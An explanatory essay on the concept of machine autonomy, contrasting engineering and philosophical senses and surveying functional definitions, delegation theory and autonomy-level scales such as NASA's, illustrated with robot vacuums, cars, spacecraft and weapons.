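# Machine autonomy as the automation of functions: who controls what between a machine and its operator

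## Two meanings of "autonomous" and the proposal to separate them

Machine autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task without a person directing it at each step. Engineers use the word "autonomous" for cars, aircraft, spacecraft and weapons, and lately for AI agents, which are software that plans and takes actions on a user's behalf. Long before that, philosophers and lawyers used the word for a person or community that governs itself by acting on its own ends or principles. Most machines that engineers call autonomous do not govern themselves in this sense, and arguments about them go wrong when someone switches between the two meanings.

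An engineer will readily call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it can clean an empty flat without anyone steering it. It leaves its dock on schedule, avoids the chairs and stairs, and returns when its battery runs low. But it did not choose to clean. A manufacturer built it for floors, a householder set the schedule, and the machine cannot switch to a different task. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) uses the same household example to identify what engineers add when they make a device autonomous. The robot vacuums as an ordinary vacuum cleaner does, but it also replaces the person's direction about when and where to vacuum.

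### Self-government

"Autonomous" combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). It first described city-states that governed themselves. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) traces today's everyday sense, making informed and uncoerced decisions, back to that usage.

Immanuel Kant moved the idea from cities to the will in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on. It is heteronomous (from *heteros*, other) when it takes its law from somewhere else, such as a ruler's command, a promised reward or a craving. Someone who follows every appetite without interference is still heteronomous, because an appetite is something a person undergoes, not a principle the person has adopted. In this tradition, then, autonomy requires more than freedom from interference, which is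 roughly what the vacuum cleaner has.

Later philosophers often relaxed Kant's view of what form the law must take but kept the idea that autonomous people endorse their own motives. Gerald Dworkin, quoted in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016), describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and then either identify with them or change them in the light of higher values. This standard is demanding, and people sometimes fail to meet it too. *Autonomy* (2020), a short guide from the University of Queensland's law school, gives the example of medical patients. Their right to decide about their own care is a foundation of medical ethics, but illness or social and economic pressure can leave them unable to do so.

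### Unattended operation, and how roboticists came to mean it

Engineers' definitions leave all of this out. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea to software, defining an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to run without the user's involvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls autonomy an engineering and deployment property and explicitly makes no assumption about consciousness.

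These definitions mostly take the machine's objectives as given. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car's purpose, to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, is fixed in advance, and "autonomous" describes only whether it can carry out that general instruction in the situations it meets. A car programmed to knock over every stop sign in the area would be equally autonomous in the engineer's sense.

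Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, explained the split between the two vocabularies historically. As robotics developed, its practitioners came to use "autonomy" for the independent performance of tasks, while philosophers were interested in the capacity to choose goals for oneself. The limits of earlier machines help explain the roboticists' usage. A robot on an assembly line performs delicate work reliably because, as Totschnig notes, people have meticulously prepared its surroundings. Froese (2007), in *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift*, recounts that early AI programs similarly ran into trouble whenever researchers took them out of simplified "toy worlds", and that in the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others turned to robots that sense and act in real surroundings. People working on that problem were impressed when a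 robot kept going in an unprepared environment with nobody controlling it. They had little reason to ask where its goals came from, since the lab had set them.

The 2007 post *Autonomy*, on the Institutional Robotics blog, gives Haselager's definition for this usage: an autonomous agent copes with unpredictable events, under all reasonable conditions, without turning to an outside designer, operator or controller. According to the post, philosophers tend to object that such a robot does not act for reasons of its own, since programmers and designers supply all its goals. Roboticists can answer that they have no use for this "free-will concept of autonomy", and some mechanistic philosophers, who doubt that even adult humans have real choices, will support them. Neither side addresses the other's point, and the two can agree on every fact about the vacuum cleaner and still disagree about whether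 it is autonomous. Haselager concluded that this difference in interpretation rules out a straightforward debate.

Smithers had already complained, in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* (1997), that the word's use in AI and robotics was weak, because existing terms drew the same distinctions better, and varied, because no single concept lay behind it. After more than a decade of international talks on autonomous weapons, Lundgren and Wood still aimed, among other things, to stop scholars and practitioners from "talking past one another" in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

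Haselager also tried to connect the two meanings by asking what makes a goal one's own. He argued that a system can own a goal it never chose if the goal arises from the continuing effort of its body and control system to keep themselves stable, so a robot that regulates its own energy level is in some way pursuing a goal of its own. The vacuum cleaner's return to its dock looks like a weak case of this, because a programmer wrote the docking rule to get the floors cleaned, and a flat battery is more a nuisance to the householder than a danger to the machine. Froese describes a stricter view, held by the enactivists in cognitive science, who count a system as autonomous only if it produces and maintains itself, as a living organism does. The AI systems of the time did not meet that test. Ownership through the body may be a good research question, but it does little to resolve the ambiguity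 of "autonomous" because it adds another meaning to those already in use.

### An argument that needs both meanings

Confusing the two meanings of "autonomous" can lead to bad conclusions about who is to blame. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, and someone reasons as follows.

1. The car is autonomous.
2. An autonomous agent chooses what it does and answers for its choices.
3. So the car, and not its maker or its user, answers for the collision.

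Premise 1 is true if "autonomous" means that the car drives without a person's intervention. Premise 2 is plausible if the word means self-government. The conclusion follows only if both premises are true under the same meaning, and neither meaning makes both true. If the word means unattended operation throughout, premise 2 is false, because the vacuum cleaner also runs unattended and nobody thinks it is responsible for a broken lamp. If it means self-government throughout, premise 1 becomes a large claim about the car's ends that nobody has argued for.

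Hakli and Mäkelä reject this inference. They write that the engineering notion is not relevant to attributions of moral responsibility, which typically also require something like the capacity to choose one's goals and act freely. They add that even building consciousness, emotions and critical reflection into a robot might not be enough, because on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view it matters how an agent acquired its capacities. Mele imagines psychological twins with identical minds, one of whom acquired her values authentically while the other received hers through outside manipulation, and holds that only the first is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in the position of the manipulated twin because it was engineered.

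Totschnig is more open to the idea of a self-governing machine. The usual objection is that a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal and changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig replies that an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, which can change. For example, an AI with the goal of maximising the number of paper clips must at some point decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip. This argument is about what is possible in general, and Totschnig does not suggest that anyone could build such a machine in 2020. Whichever side is right, the argument about the car fails, because the absence of a driver is no evidence that the car governs itself.

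In print, the shift from one meaning to the other is usually less obvious. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) begins its account of theories of autonomy by stating that autonomy is to self-govern, and in the next sentence moves with a "Hence" to the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. That inference is unsupported, since a robot vacuum cleaner needs no real-time intervention but does not govern itself.

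A subtler version puts both meanings on one scale. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully distinguishes weak autonomy, in which an agent chooses the means to goals it was given, from strong autonomy, in which it sets its own goals and values, but then places both on a continuous spectrum. Lundgren and Wood also recommend a sliding scale, from automatic devices to full moral agents. This fits poorly with their own statement that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a philosophically, ethically or legally relevant way. A single scale makes it easy to think that a machine gets closer to having its own goals whenever its operator intervenes less. A vacuum cleaner that runs unattended for a year instead of a week is a better appliance, but it is no closer to having goals of its own.

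Some aspects of self-government do seem to come in degrees. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, describes Margaret Boden's analysis, in which an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its behaviour, the more its inner mechanisms have organised themselves, and the more it can reflect on and alter them. But these criteria don't measure how long an operator can safely leave a machine unattended, so they don't support a single scale of autonomy.

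The ambiguity can also lead to the opposite mistake of thinking that a machine raises no special worry because it has no will of its own and so is not *really* autonomous. A car with no goals of its own can still run someone over while nobody is watching the road. Wheeler thinks the more pressing concern may well lie with systems that are autonomous only in the milder sense that people cede control to them, such as vehicles, weapons, financial software and medical assistants.

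### Naming the functions instead

Some proposals would drop the idea of self-government for machines and define the engineering sense of "autonomous" more precisely.

An artefact is something people make for a purpose, here a machine or a piece of software. Its operator is the person who uses or supervises it while it works. The vacuum cleaner's operator is the householder, not the company that designed it or the landlord who may own it. A function is a part of a task that someone can describe and assign to a person or a machine separately from the rest. Cleaning a floor involves deciding when to clean, picking a route, noticing the stairs, lifting the dirt and emptying the bin. A householder who sets a schedule decides when to clean, lets the machine pick the route, and in most homes still empties the bin.

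Automation means having a machine perform a function that a person performed or could have performed. Delegation means handing a function to another party, who then performs it on the delegator's behalf. They often go together, but each can occur alone. A householder who hires a human cleaner delegates the cleaning without automating it. A cleaning robot's stair detection is automated, but the householder may never have delegated it or even known about it, because the manufacturer built it in. A human cleaner can also refuse the job or negotiate its terms, whereas delegating to a machine involves no such agreement.

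This broad sense of automation covers machines that engineers would classify differently. Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as a subset of automation, distinguished by active decision-making in situations that designers could not list in advance. In their terms, a welding robot that corrects its movements by feedback is ordinary automation, since engineers have arranged the factory around it. A description of functions can record this difference by stating the conditions under which the machine does its part, such as a prepared factory floor or any public road.

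The functional proposal is to call a machine autonomous only with respect to a stated function, meaning only that it performs that function, under stated conditions, without intervention by a stated party. A description of the machine must still specify which functions people have handed to it and what control the operator and others keep over each. Andrew Williams developed a similar definition in a NATO volume on autonomous systems, and Lundgren and Wood also favor speaking of "autonomous functions" over autonomous vehicles or systems.

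Describing the car in these terms prevents the bad argument. The car steered, braked and kept its lane on a mapped road without the driver's intervention, but that by itself does not establish who is to blame. Assigning blame also requires finding out who set the speed limit the car observed, who could have stopped it, and whether that person had any real chance to.

To succeed, the proposal must specify which functions to list, but people can divide a task in many ways, some of which will hide the function that caused the harm. It must also specify whose control it means, because a manufacturer may be able to change remotely what a driver cannot change at all. Finally, it must show that leaving self-government out of the definition loses nothing important. If a machine did come to revise its own goals, as Totschnig thinks possible, a list of delegated functions might not record this. Readers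 may also keep taking the word in its older sense however it is defined, which is why some critics would rather drop it.

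## Defining autonomy for a function instead of a whole machine

In his chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a NATO volume for defence policymakers, Andrew Williams applies the word "autonomous" to functions rather than whole systems. The chapter came out of a study that 19 nations, NATO and the European Union ran in 2013 and 2014. Williams collected existing definitions, looked for what they had in common and took the results to workshops of experts, who could not agree on how to characterise an autonomous system. He would have liked to drop the phrase "autonomous system", but concedes that too many people use it, and offers "autonomous functioning in a system" as a more careful substitute.

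### Where a system ends

The word "system" was part of the trouble. Williams quotes seven technical definitions, all of which describe something with parts, but none helps determine where a system ends. His own nested examples range from a microchip to flight controls, an aeroplane, an aeroplane with its crew or ground control, and a country's whole defence. A Predator drone is unmanned, but the system that includes the operator and large ground crew who keep it flying is manned.

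By "system", defence planners usually mean the whole operation, including its people, so a fully autonomous system would have no human control at all. Williams thinks no defence system is like that. On his analysis, what people call a higher level of autonomy is a transfer of control from one part of the system to another, typically from staff on the ground to the aircraft. If the system is defined as the aircraft alone, this transfer looks like a machine starting to act by itself.

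Baker and Phillips (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*. They decline to define autonomy and instead grade a whole spacecraft from 0 to 5 by how much its onboard software does without the ground. They need a second scale for the ground station because software there can also take over from the human controllers. A satellite could be at level 0, commanded entirely from the ground, while the ground software planned and ran the mission at level 4 and only reported to people. That satellite would depend completely on the ground but hardly at all on people, and a single grade for the satellite can't express both facts.

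Whether anyone is on board matters little. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, gives the example of a collision-avoidance system that takes control of a military aircraft when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. For those few seconds, the aircraft performs a function without its pilot. Williams proposes describing such cases by naming the functions that designers handed over to the machine. In one of his model sentences, designers have made a reconnaissance plane's flight, target selection and data processing autonomous, and he adds that it makes no difference whether the plane carries a crew.

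He had other complaints about the term "autonomous system". Readers who take "autonomous" in its human sense either misuse the word or become more cautious than the machine warrants. The term also singles out one feature of a machine, like calling a vehicle "radio-enabled" when nearly every vehicle has a radio. And it doesn't specify which of the system's functions, potentially millions of them, the speaker means.

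### Williams's definition, clause by clause

The opening words, "autonomous functioning in a system", are meant to remove what Williams calls an implied grammar of possession. "A system with autonomous capabilities" still sounds as if the system owns a quality called autonomy. He then allows "system with autonomous functions" as a label for a particular machine. This brings back the grammar of possession, but it at least prompts readers to ask which functions are autonomous.

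The next clause of the definition applies autonomy to "a system, platform, or software" with the ability to complete a task. The definition lists all three because a platform, such as the drone itself, is only part of a system, and because the function often originates in the software. The word "ability" also matters, since a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean alone keeps that ability even when its owner chooses to steer it by phone.

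Williams calls it a key criterion that the machine completes the task "without human intervention", but he does not say which human he means or when the intervention would have to happen. This matters because people switch the machine on and tell it what to do. Scharre's simpler definition clarifies the timing by adding that the machine works on its own once activated, but it doesn't specify which human either.

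The definition next requires that the behaviour result from computer programming interacting with the surroundings. The computer scientists at the workshops suggested this clause because without it the definition would also fit animals, such as a spider that completes a web without human intervention.

Williams adds that a platform may perform the function alone or share it with other parts of the system. The behaviour "may include" reasoning and problem solving, adaptation to the unexpected, self-direction and learning. Earlier drafts required all of these, but workshop participants preferred a looser definition. It is unclear whether the definition requires any of them. Read literally, "may include" makes none compulsory, but Williams says in his notes on the definition that autonomous behaviour must show at least one.

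Under the next clause, which functions are autonomous and how far operators can direct or cancel them depend on design trade-offs, mission complexity, the operating environment, and law or policy. An operator may therefore keep the power to cancel a function that the machine performs autonomously. The final part, which Williams marks as optional, contrasts autonomous functions with automated ones, whose inputs, rules and outputs are fixed.

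The US Department of Defense had used similar wording in 2012, which Tim McFarland, who studies the law of autonomous weapons, quotes in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). The Department defined autonomy as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or, within programmed limits, "self-governing". Like Williams, the Department ties the word to one action, so an aircraft can land autonomously while its crew chooses the target. But it counts automatic action as autonomous, which Williams's optional ending does not, and it returns to the language of self-government, though in quotation marks. It also treats autonomy as a capability that a system has, without mentioning anyone the system is autonomous *from*.

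### A relation with four places

Williams thought that last omission was a mistake. Autonomy, he writes, is relational, unlike colour, mass or temperature. Someone can weigh a vacuum cleaner without knowing who owns it or where it will run, but examining the machine alone won't show whether it is autonomous, just as examining a house alone won't show whether it is next door. The University of Queensland guide *Autonomy* likewise says that a thing can be autonomous only from someone or something else.

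Written out as a relation, the functional definition reads:

> Machine *m* is autonomous from party *p* in function *f* under conditions *c* if, whenever *c* holds, *m* can complete *f* without *p* intervening.

We can write this relation as *A*(*m*, *p*, *f*, *c*). "Intervening" means doing part of the function, or correcting it, while the machine is working. Preparation does not count as intervening, so a machine can satisfy the relation and still be under what McFarland describes as control applied in advance.

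The form of the relation implies that if it holds under some conditions, it also holds under any narrower ones, since a machine that copes with every flat copes with every tidy flat. In symbols, if *c*′ implies *c*, then *A*(*m*, *p*, *f*, *c*) implies *A*(*m*, *p*, *f*, *c*′). The reverse does not follow, so a car's good record on a test track does not establish much about how it will perform on public roads.

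The party *p* must also be outside *m*. If *m* is the Predator together with its crew, asking whether *m* is autonomous from its pilot makes no sense, because the pilot is part of *m*. Much of Williams's trouble with "autonomous system" comes from defining systems to include the people whose intervention is in question.

A machine can be autonomous from each member of a group and still depend on the group. Suppose Ann and Ben share a flat, the robot's bin fills up every week, and each of them will empty it if the other does not. The robot can keep the floors clean for a month without Ann or without Ben, but it needs at least one of them. Likewise, a fleet of driverless cars that any of fifty remote staff could rescue would be autonomous from each of the fifty but dependent on them as a group. If a company truthfully said that its cars need no particular person, a listener might easily think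 that they need nobody.

In this example, a robot vacuum cleaner plans its own route, and technicians at the manufacturer's help desk correct its map over the internet when it gets lost. The first row of the table gives the starting case, and each later row changes only one place.

| Place changed | Machine *m* | Party *p* | Function *f* | Conditions *c* | Does the relation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
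| None | robot vacuum cleaner | householder | choosing a route | tidy flat, doors open | Yes |
| Party | robot vacuum cleaner | manufacturer | choosing a route | tidy flat, doors open | No, a technician sometimes corrects the map |
| Function | robot vacuum cleaner | householder | emptying the bin | tidy flat, doors open | No, the householder empties it |
| Conditions | robot vacuum cleaner | householder | choosing a route | cables and socks on the floor | No, the householder has to free it |
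| Machine | ordinary upright vacuum cleaner | householder | choosing a route | tidy flat, doors open | No, the householder pushes it |

The robot and its software are the same in the first four rows, but the answer changes from yes to no. The answer also depends on what counts as part of *m*. If the householder buys a dock that sucks the dirt out of the robot, the robot and dock together can empty the bin unaided until the dock's own bag fills up, even though the robot itself hasn't changed.

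The four places also help separate three ideas that, according to Scharre, people run together under the word "autonomy". The first is who is in command. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for a person, "on the loop" if it works alone while a person watches and can step in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can interrupt it. The second is how complicated the machine is, from a trip wire or an old mechanical thermostat up to a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. The third is the kind of decision the machine takes over. Scharre treats these as independent dimensions, and his best illustration compares a land mine with a toaster. Both work by very simple mechanical switches and leave humans out of the loop once someone has activated them, but they perform different tasks.

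The kind of decision is *f*. Complexity is not a separate term in the relation, and probably should not be. A simple machine in easy surroundings may need as little help as a sophisticated one in difficult surroundings, and where sophistication helps, it does so by widening the range of conditions the machine can handle. Williams similarly writes that the difference between automatic and autonomous is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control is appropriate, though he thinks it matters for understanding what autonomy is.

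Command fits the four-place relation less neatly because it involves two separate questions, whether the machine needs the person and whether the person could step in anyway. The relation covers only the first, so a machine with a human on the loop and one with a human out of the loop can both satisfy it.

An example from Lodwich (2016), *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an avowedly opinionated essay, shows why that limit matters. A highly automated weapon looks automatic to its operator and autonomous to the opponent, who cannot control it. The operator differs from the opponent in being able to call the weapon off. Changing *p* from operator to opponent may not capture this difference, because the relation as defined could hold for both. The weapon needs no help from the opponent, and during an attack it may need none from the operator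 either.

Lodwich, then, uses "autonomous from" to mean "beyond the control of". If it meant only "without help from", every machine would be autonomous from strangers. That weaker reading is informative only when *p* is someone who might otherwise have performed or corrected the function. Even then, a separate statement is needed because it doesn't specify who can stop the machine. Lodwich adds that a weapon could become autonomous if its authorised controls failed and locked the operator out. The weapon would need no less help than before, but the operator would have lost control of it.

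### Autonomy within a delegated task

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers on software agents, described autonomy as a relation well before the NATO study. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) claimed that autonomy is a relational concept and distinguished an agent's autonomy from its environment, meaning the stimuli that act on it, from its autonomy from other agents. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) define the relation more fully by saying that an agent is autonomous from, or dependent on, the environment or other agents with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it is to achieve.

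Their relation is roughly the same as the four-place one, with the goal in place of *f*. The main difference is that an agent can be autonomous *from* its environment, whereas the four-place form includes the environment in the conditions. For example, their relation can describe a robot vacuum cleaner as dependent on the wall socket for electricity, while the four-place form makes a working socket part of *c*. The choice matters little when the question is who controls a machine, since nobody can hold a socket accountable.

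In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Castelfranchi and Falcone argued that the notion of autonomy should be based on different kinds and levels of delegation. They set out the details in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). A client *A* delegates a task *τ* to a contractor *B*, where *τ* is a pair (*α*, *g*) of an action and the state of the world it should bring about.

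In the weakest form of delegation, the client wants a task done, believes that the contractor, *B*, can do it and will do it in time, prefers to have it done that way, and so plans not to do it personally. Somebody who leaves crumbs on the floor because a flatmate's robot vacuum runs at nine has delegated the cleaning in this sense. Nobody has requested or agreed to anything, and Falcone and Castelfranchi allow that the contractor at this level may have no mind. This is broader than delegation as the handing over of a function, since nobody has handed anything over. Strict delegation needs an agreement, with beliefs on both sides and a commitment from the contractor, so a vacuum cleaner cannot take part in it. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi separates the basic notion from the institutional kind found in organisations, in which the delegator also passes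 on resources and some responsibility or duty. A person can therefore delegate a task to a machine in the basic sense without passing on any responsibility.

For Falcone and Castelfranchi, the contractor becomes more autonomous "regarding that task" as the client specifies less, does less of the checking or leaves more of the decisions to it. The client may specify every step, which makes the task closed, or only the result, which makes it open. A householder can tell the robot to go down the hall twice at full suction, or just to get the flat clean. The client can check the result, give the checking to a third party, leave it to the contractor or drop it. A householder who trusts the robot's "cleaning complete" message has left the checking to the robot.

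The four-place relation can express most of this by naming more functions. Choosing the route is one function and checking the floor afterwards is another, and a client who leaves a task more open hands over more of them. Listing the functions is more informative than calling the contractor "more autonomous" because it shows what the client gave up. It also matches the 1999 paper's decision to mention agents that find their own goals but leave those goals aside.

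Some of Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory does not translate into the relation *A*(*m*, *p*, *f*, *c*). They are interested in contractors that depart from a request in order to be helpful. A contractor may do more than the client asked, reach the requested result by a different plan, or set the request aside for the sake of an interest the client overlooked. Suppose a robot told to vacuum the kitchen goes on to vacuum the hall, where the householder has just put down fresh varnish. The relation may well be true with cleaning the hall as *f*, even though nobody asked for that. Falcone and Castelfranchi list this sort of trouble as a lack of coordination, in which one agent changes its share of a plan without regard to the rest. The relation can show that a machine performs a function unaided, but not whether anyone wanted it to.

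The amount of autonomy can also change during the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, tie it to how open and how strong the delegation is, how far the agent may renegotiate the task, and how much and what kind of control the client keeps. Either side can adjust the arrangement, and the client typically does so because of a crisis of trust. For example, after the varnish incident, the householder shuts the hall door and starts picking the rooms by hand. Because the arrangement can change from one day to the next, a description of a machine's autonomy ought to carry a date.

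### Thermostats and land mines

This definition is broad enough to include very simple machines. A thermostat switches the boiler on without anyone's intervention, so it is autonomous from the householder in that function, under ordinary indoor conditions. James Watt's centrifugal governor of about 1788, which regulated the speed of a steam engine, also seems to qualify, as does a land mine. McFarland notes that some writers describe a mine as "selecting" its target with a pressure sensor and attacking with no further human action. A critic may fairly question whether a term that covers all of these machines is useful.

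Williams's definition seems better than the four-place relation at excluding thermostats. An old mechanical thermostat runs no computer program, and a programmable one follows fixed rules, so it would count as automated rather than autonomous. Williams also remarks that most of the defence systems then labelled autonomous would be better described as automatic. But the programming clause, which was included to exclude spiders, gives odd results for mines. A purely mechanical mine falls outside the definition, while one with a small processor and some ability to adapt might fall inside it, even if both lie in the same field and kill whoever steps on them.

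McFarland instead counts a thermostat as slightly autonomous. This view treats pursuing a goal, sensing the surroundings and acting on them as matters of degree, and McFarland expressly rejects the opinion that autonomous systems form a rigidly defined class, separate from merely automated ones. In practice, people keep the word "autonomous" for machines that do complicated tasks in uncertain surroundings, where nobody can foresee the exact sequence of steps, and regulators mostly care about those machines. A device must still detect changes and respond to them to have any autonomy, so a doorstop doesn't qualify, because it holds a door open without supervision but senses nothing.

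This reply seems right, but the degrees come from comparing cases. With all four places filled, the relation either holds or fails. One machine may cope with a wider range of conditions than another, perform more of the functions in a task, or need fewer of the people involved. These comparisons can disagree, so they do not form a single scale. The Queensland guide *Autonomy* distinguishes how often a machine needs a person from how detailed the person's instructions have to be. Suppose one aircraft accepts the instruction "fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" but needs help every half hour, while another needs a full list of coordinates and altitudes but then flies for six hours without help. Neither is simply the more autonomous aircraft, since the first needs less detailed instructions but the second needs a person less often.

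In the functional sense, "autonomous" is neither a mark of distinction nor a warning. People expect it to be one or the other, which is another reason the thermostat example troubles them. Knowing only that a device is autonomous tells someone very little about whether to worry, because that depends on the function and the conditions. A thermostat automates the heating of a room under conditions the householder knows well, whereas a mine automates its own detonation and can be set off by any heavy enough footstep, a soldier's or a child's, perhaps years after the people who laid it have left.

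## Dividing a task into functions

The relation *A*(*m*, *p*, *f*, *c*) includes a function *f* but doesn't specify which functions make up a task. Someone has to divide the task into parts and name them before claiming that a machine performs *f* without help. Engineers have published many ways of doing this. Some list the steps in the order they happen and others group the work by purpose, so two careful people can describe the same machine with lists that hardly overlap.

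### Four stages, from sensing to acting

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an influential division in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguish four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Acquiring information includes sensing, monitoring and drawing a person's attention to something. Analysis includes processing the data and making predictions from it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

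A smoke alarm, for example, automates the first two stages, sensing and analysis. It detects particles in the air and compares the amount with a threshold, but the people in the building decide whether to leave and then walk out. A sprinkler automates all four stages. In a common design, heat bursts a small glass bulb, which releases the water. That one event covers the sensing, analysis, selection and most of the action. The stages describe the job, and a device can do the whole job without having a separate part for each stage.

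The model takes its stages from a simple picture of how a person processes information, which researchers have questioned. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agree that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the results of working with automation probably depend on more than information processing. This is a serious problem for predicting an operator's performance from the model, but it matters less for recording who does what, since a list of stages can be useful for that even if it doesn't describe human thinking well.

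### The NASA scale

In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski gave each stage its own scale of autonomy. They worked at NASA's Johnson Space Center on flight-management software for a planned Orbital Space Plane, and the question they heard most was how autonomous the software should be. In the literature they consulted, the usual assumption was that more autonomy was better. They concluded that designers should ask the question separately for each function, and they called the word "autonomous" dangerous because people take it to mean that the computer is responsible for everything.

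The stages are named observe, orient, decide and act, after the military strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop". The loop adds two things to the plain sequence. First, a decision can lead to a request for more data or a new analysis instead of an action. Second, some control runs in the background. The spacecraft's guidance software keeps flying the programmed course unless a person or the flight manager instructs it otherwise, so on a perfectly normal flight the flight manager never acts.

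An older list, Sheridan's ten levels of automation, mixed making decisions with carrying them out. Proud and colleagues instead wrote eight levels for each of the four functions. Five of the eight are roughly as follows.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person gathers and monitors all data | A person does all the analysis and interpretation | A person ranks the options alone | Only a person can execute the decision |
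| 3 | The computer displays unfiltered data, and a person remains the main monitor | The computer does most of the analysis, and a person interprets it | Both rank the options, and the person's ranking takes precedence | The computer executes after a person approves |
| 5 | The computer filters the data but doesn't prioritise it | The computer interprets the data, and a person shadows it in case of trouble | The computer ranks the options and displays all results with reasons | The computer allows a limited time for a veto |
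| 6 | The computer filters, prioritises and displays the data | The computer interprets the data and displays all results | The computer displays a shortlist with reasons | The computer executes, informs a person and allows an override afterwards |
| 8 | The computer displays no data | The computer displays no results | The computer displays no ranking | The computer executes and allows no human interaction |

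The upper levels measure the operator's access to information rather than who does the work. At levels 6 to 8 in the Observe column, the computer always gathers, filters and prioritises the data, and only how much a person sees changes. An engineer could therefore raise the software from level 6 to level 8 by switching off the display. That change may be worth recording, but the software would still be doing the same job.

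To choose a level for a function, the team first classified it as observe, orient, decide or act, then filled in a questionnaire. The questionnaire for a decide function has 35 questions. About half concern trust, such as how predictable the output is and how well a person could understand it. The rest concern costs and benefits, such as how many lines of code the function needs and how much time there is to perform it. Each half produces a number, and the designers take the lower one, since there is little point in building software that its users won't trust or in paying for more automation than is useful.

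The results cover 137 functions. The team divided a pad abort, an emergency escape before launch, into four of them. Monitoring scored 4.00, evaluation 5.74, the decision 5.84 and execution 6.63. Monitoring would have scored 7.38 on costs and benefits alone, but taking trust into account lowered its score. The team had not yet calibrated the scores against the scale, and advised using them mainly to see whether one function tended towards more autonomy than another.

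Proud and colleagues report that decide functions tended to be the least autonomous in every phase of flight, and connect this with NASA's habit of leaving decisions to people. Their final scores don't clearly support this. Before launch, all 17 observe functions scored 4.00, while the 14 decide functions averaged about 4.9. But the two numbers may not be comparable, because Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 in the Act column does not carry the same costs, training requirements or assumptions as a 5 in the Orient column.

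### Lists that cut the work differently

In *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization*, Sifakis (2018) divides the work of an autonomous agent into five functions: perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. Perception extracts relevant information from sensor data. Reflection builds a model of the surroundings and keeps it up to date. Goal management chooses which of several possible goals to pursue in the current situation, and planning works out how to reach them. Self-adaptation adjusts the other four functions through learning and reasoning, and can add or remove goals when something exceptional happens. Either a person or the machine can control each function, and the machine becomes more autonomous as it takes over from the person.

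This list adds goal management to the four stages and leaves out carrying out the action, which changes which machines count as autonomous. A washing machine that locks its door until the programme ends comes close to the top of NASA's Act column. It performs none of the functions on Sifakis's list, because its owner looked at the laundry and chose the programme. Sifakis also excludes the thermostat, partly because its temperature readings need no interpretation. Choosing goals and planning are harder for a chess robot, but its board is fully visible and unambiguous. A self-driving car faces difficulties with all five functions on the list.

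A machine can manage goals in this sense without governing itself. A football-playing robot, for example, can switch from attack to defence without having chosen to play. The list makes it possible to record separately who chooses between goals, whereas the four stages include that choice in "selecting an action".

Baker and Phillips recently divided a spacecraft's work by purpose into four high-level functions: survival, success, collective and contextualising situations. Survival means keeping the machine safe and working, although a larger system may sacrifice one of its parts, as when a fuse blows to protect a circuit. Success means accomplishing the mission. The collective function is working with other machines and people, including reporting and taking commands. Contextualising situations, probably the hardest, means noticing hazards and opportunities, applying past experience to new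 circumstances and planning accordingly.

Each of these purposes can involve all four stages. To survive a failing battery, for example, a satellite has to detect the fault, work out what it means, choose a remedy and apply it. Dividing functions by purpose also shows differences in independence that a single grade hides. At level 3 of the scale in Baker and Phillips, the onboard software may fix faults without approval from the ground, but it must submit its mission plans and wait for approval. The satellite therefore has a lot of independence in survival and much less in success. The scale has no level for a satellite that is free to run its mission but must ask before fixing a fault.

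### Counting and comparing profiles

The alternative to a single grade is a profile, which lists a machine's level in every function. On the NASA scale a profile has four numbers, in the order observe, orient, decide, act. There are eight possibilities for each, so the number of profiles is

8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 8⁴ = 4,096.

Williams, reviewing such scales in his chapter of Williams and Scharre, gives a formula that produces a much larger number. He counts the ways to choose *d* cells from a grid of *l* × *d*, where *l* is the number of levels and *d* the number of functions. With eight levels and four functions, that is the number of ways to choose 4 cells from 32:

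(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960.

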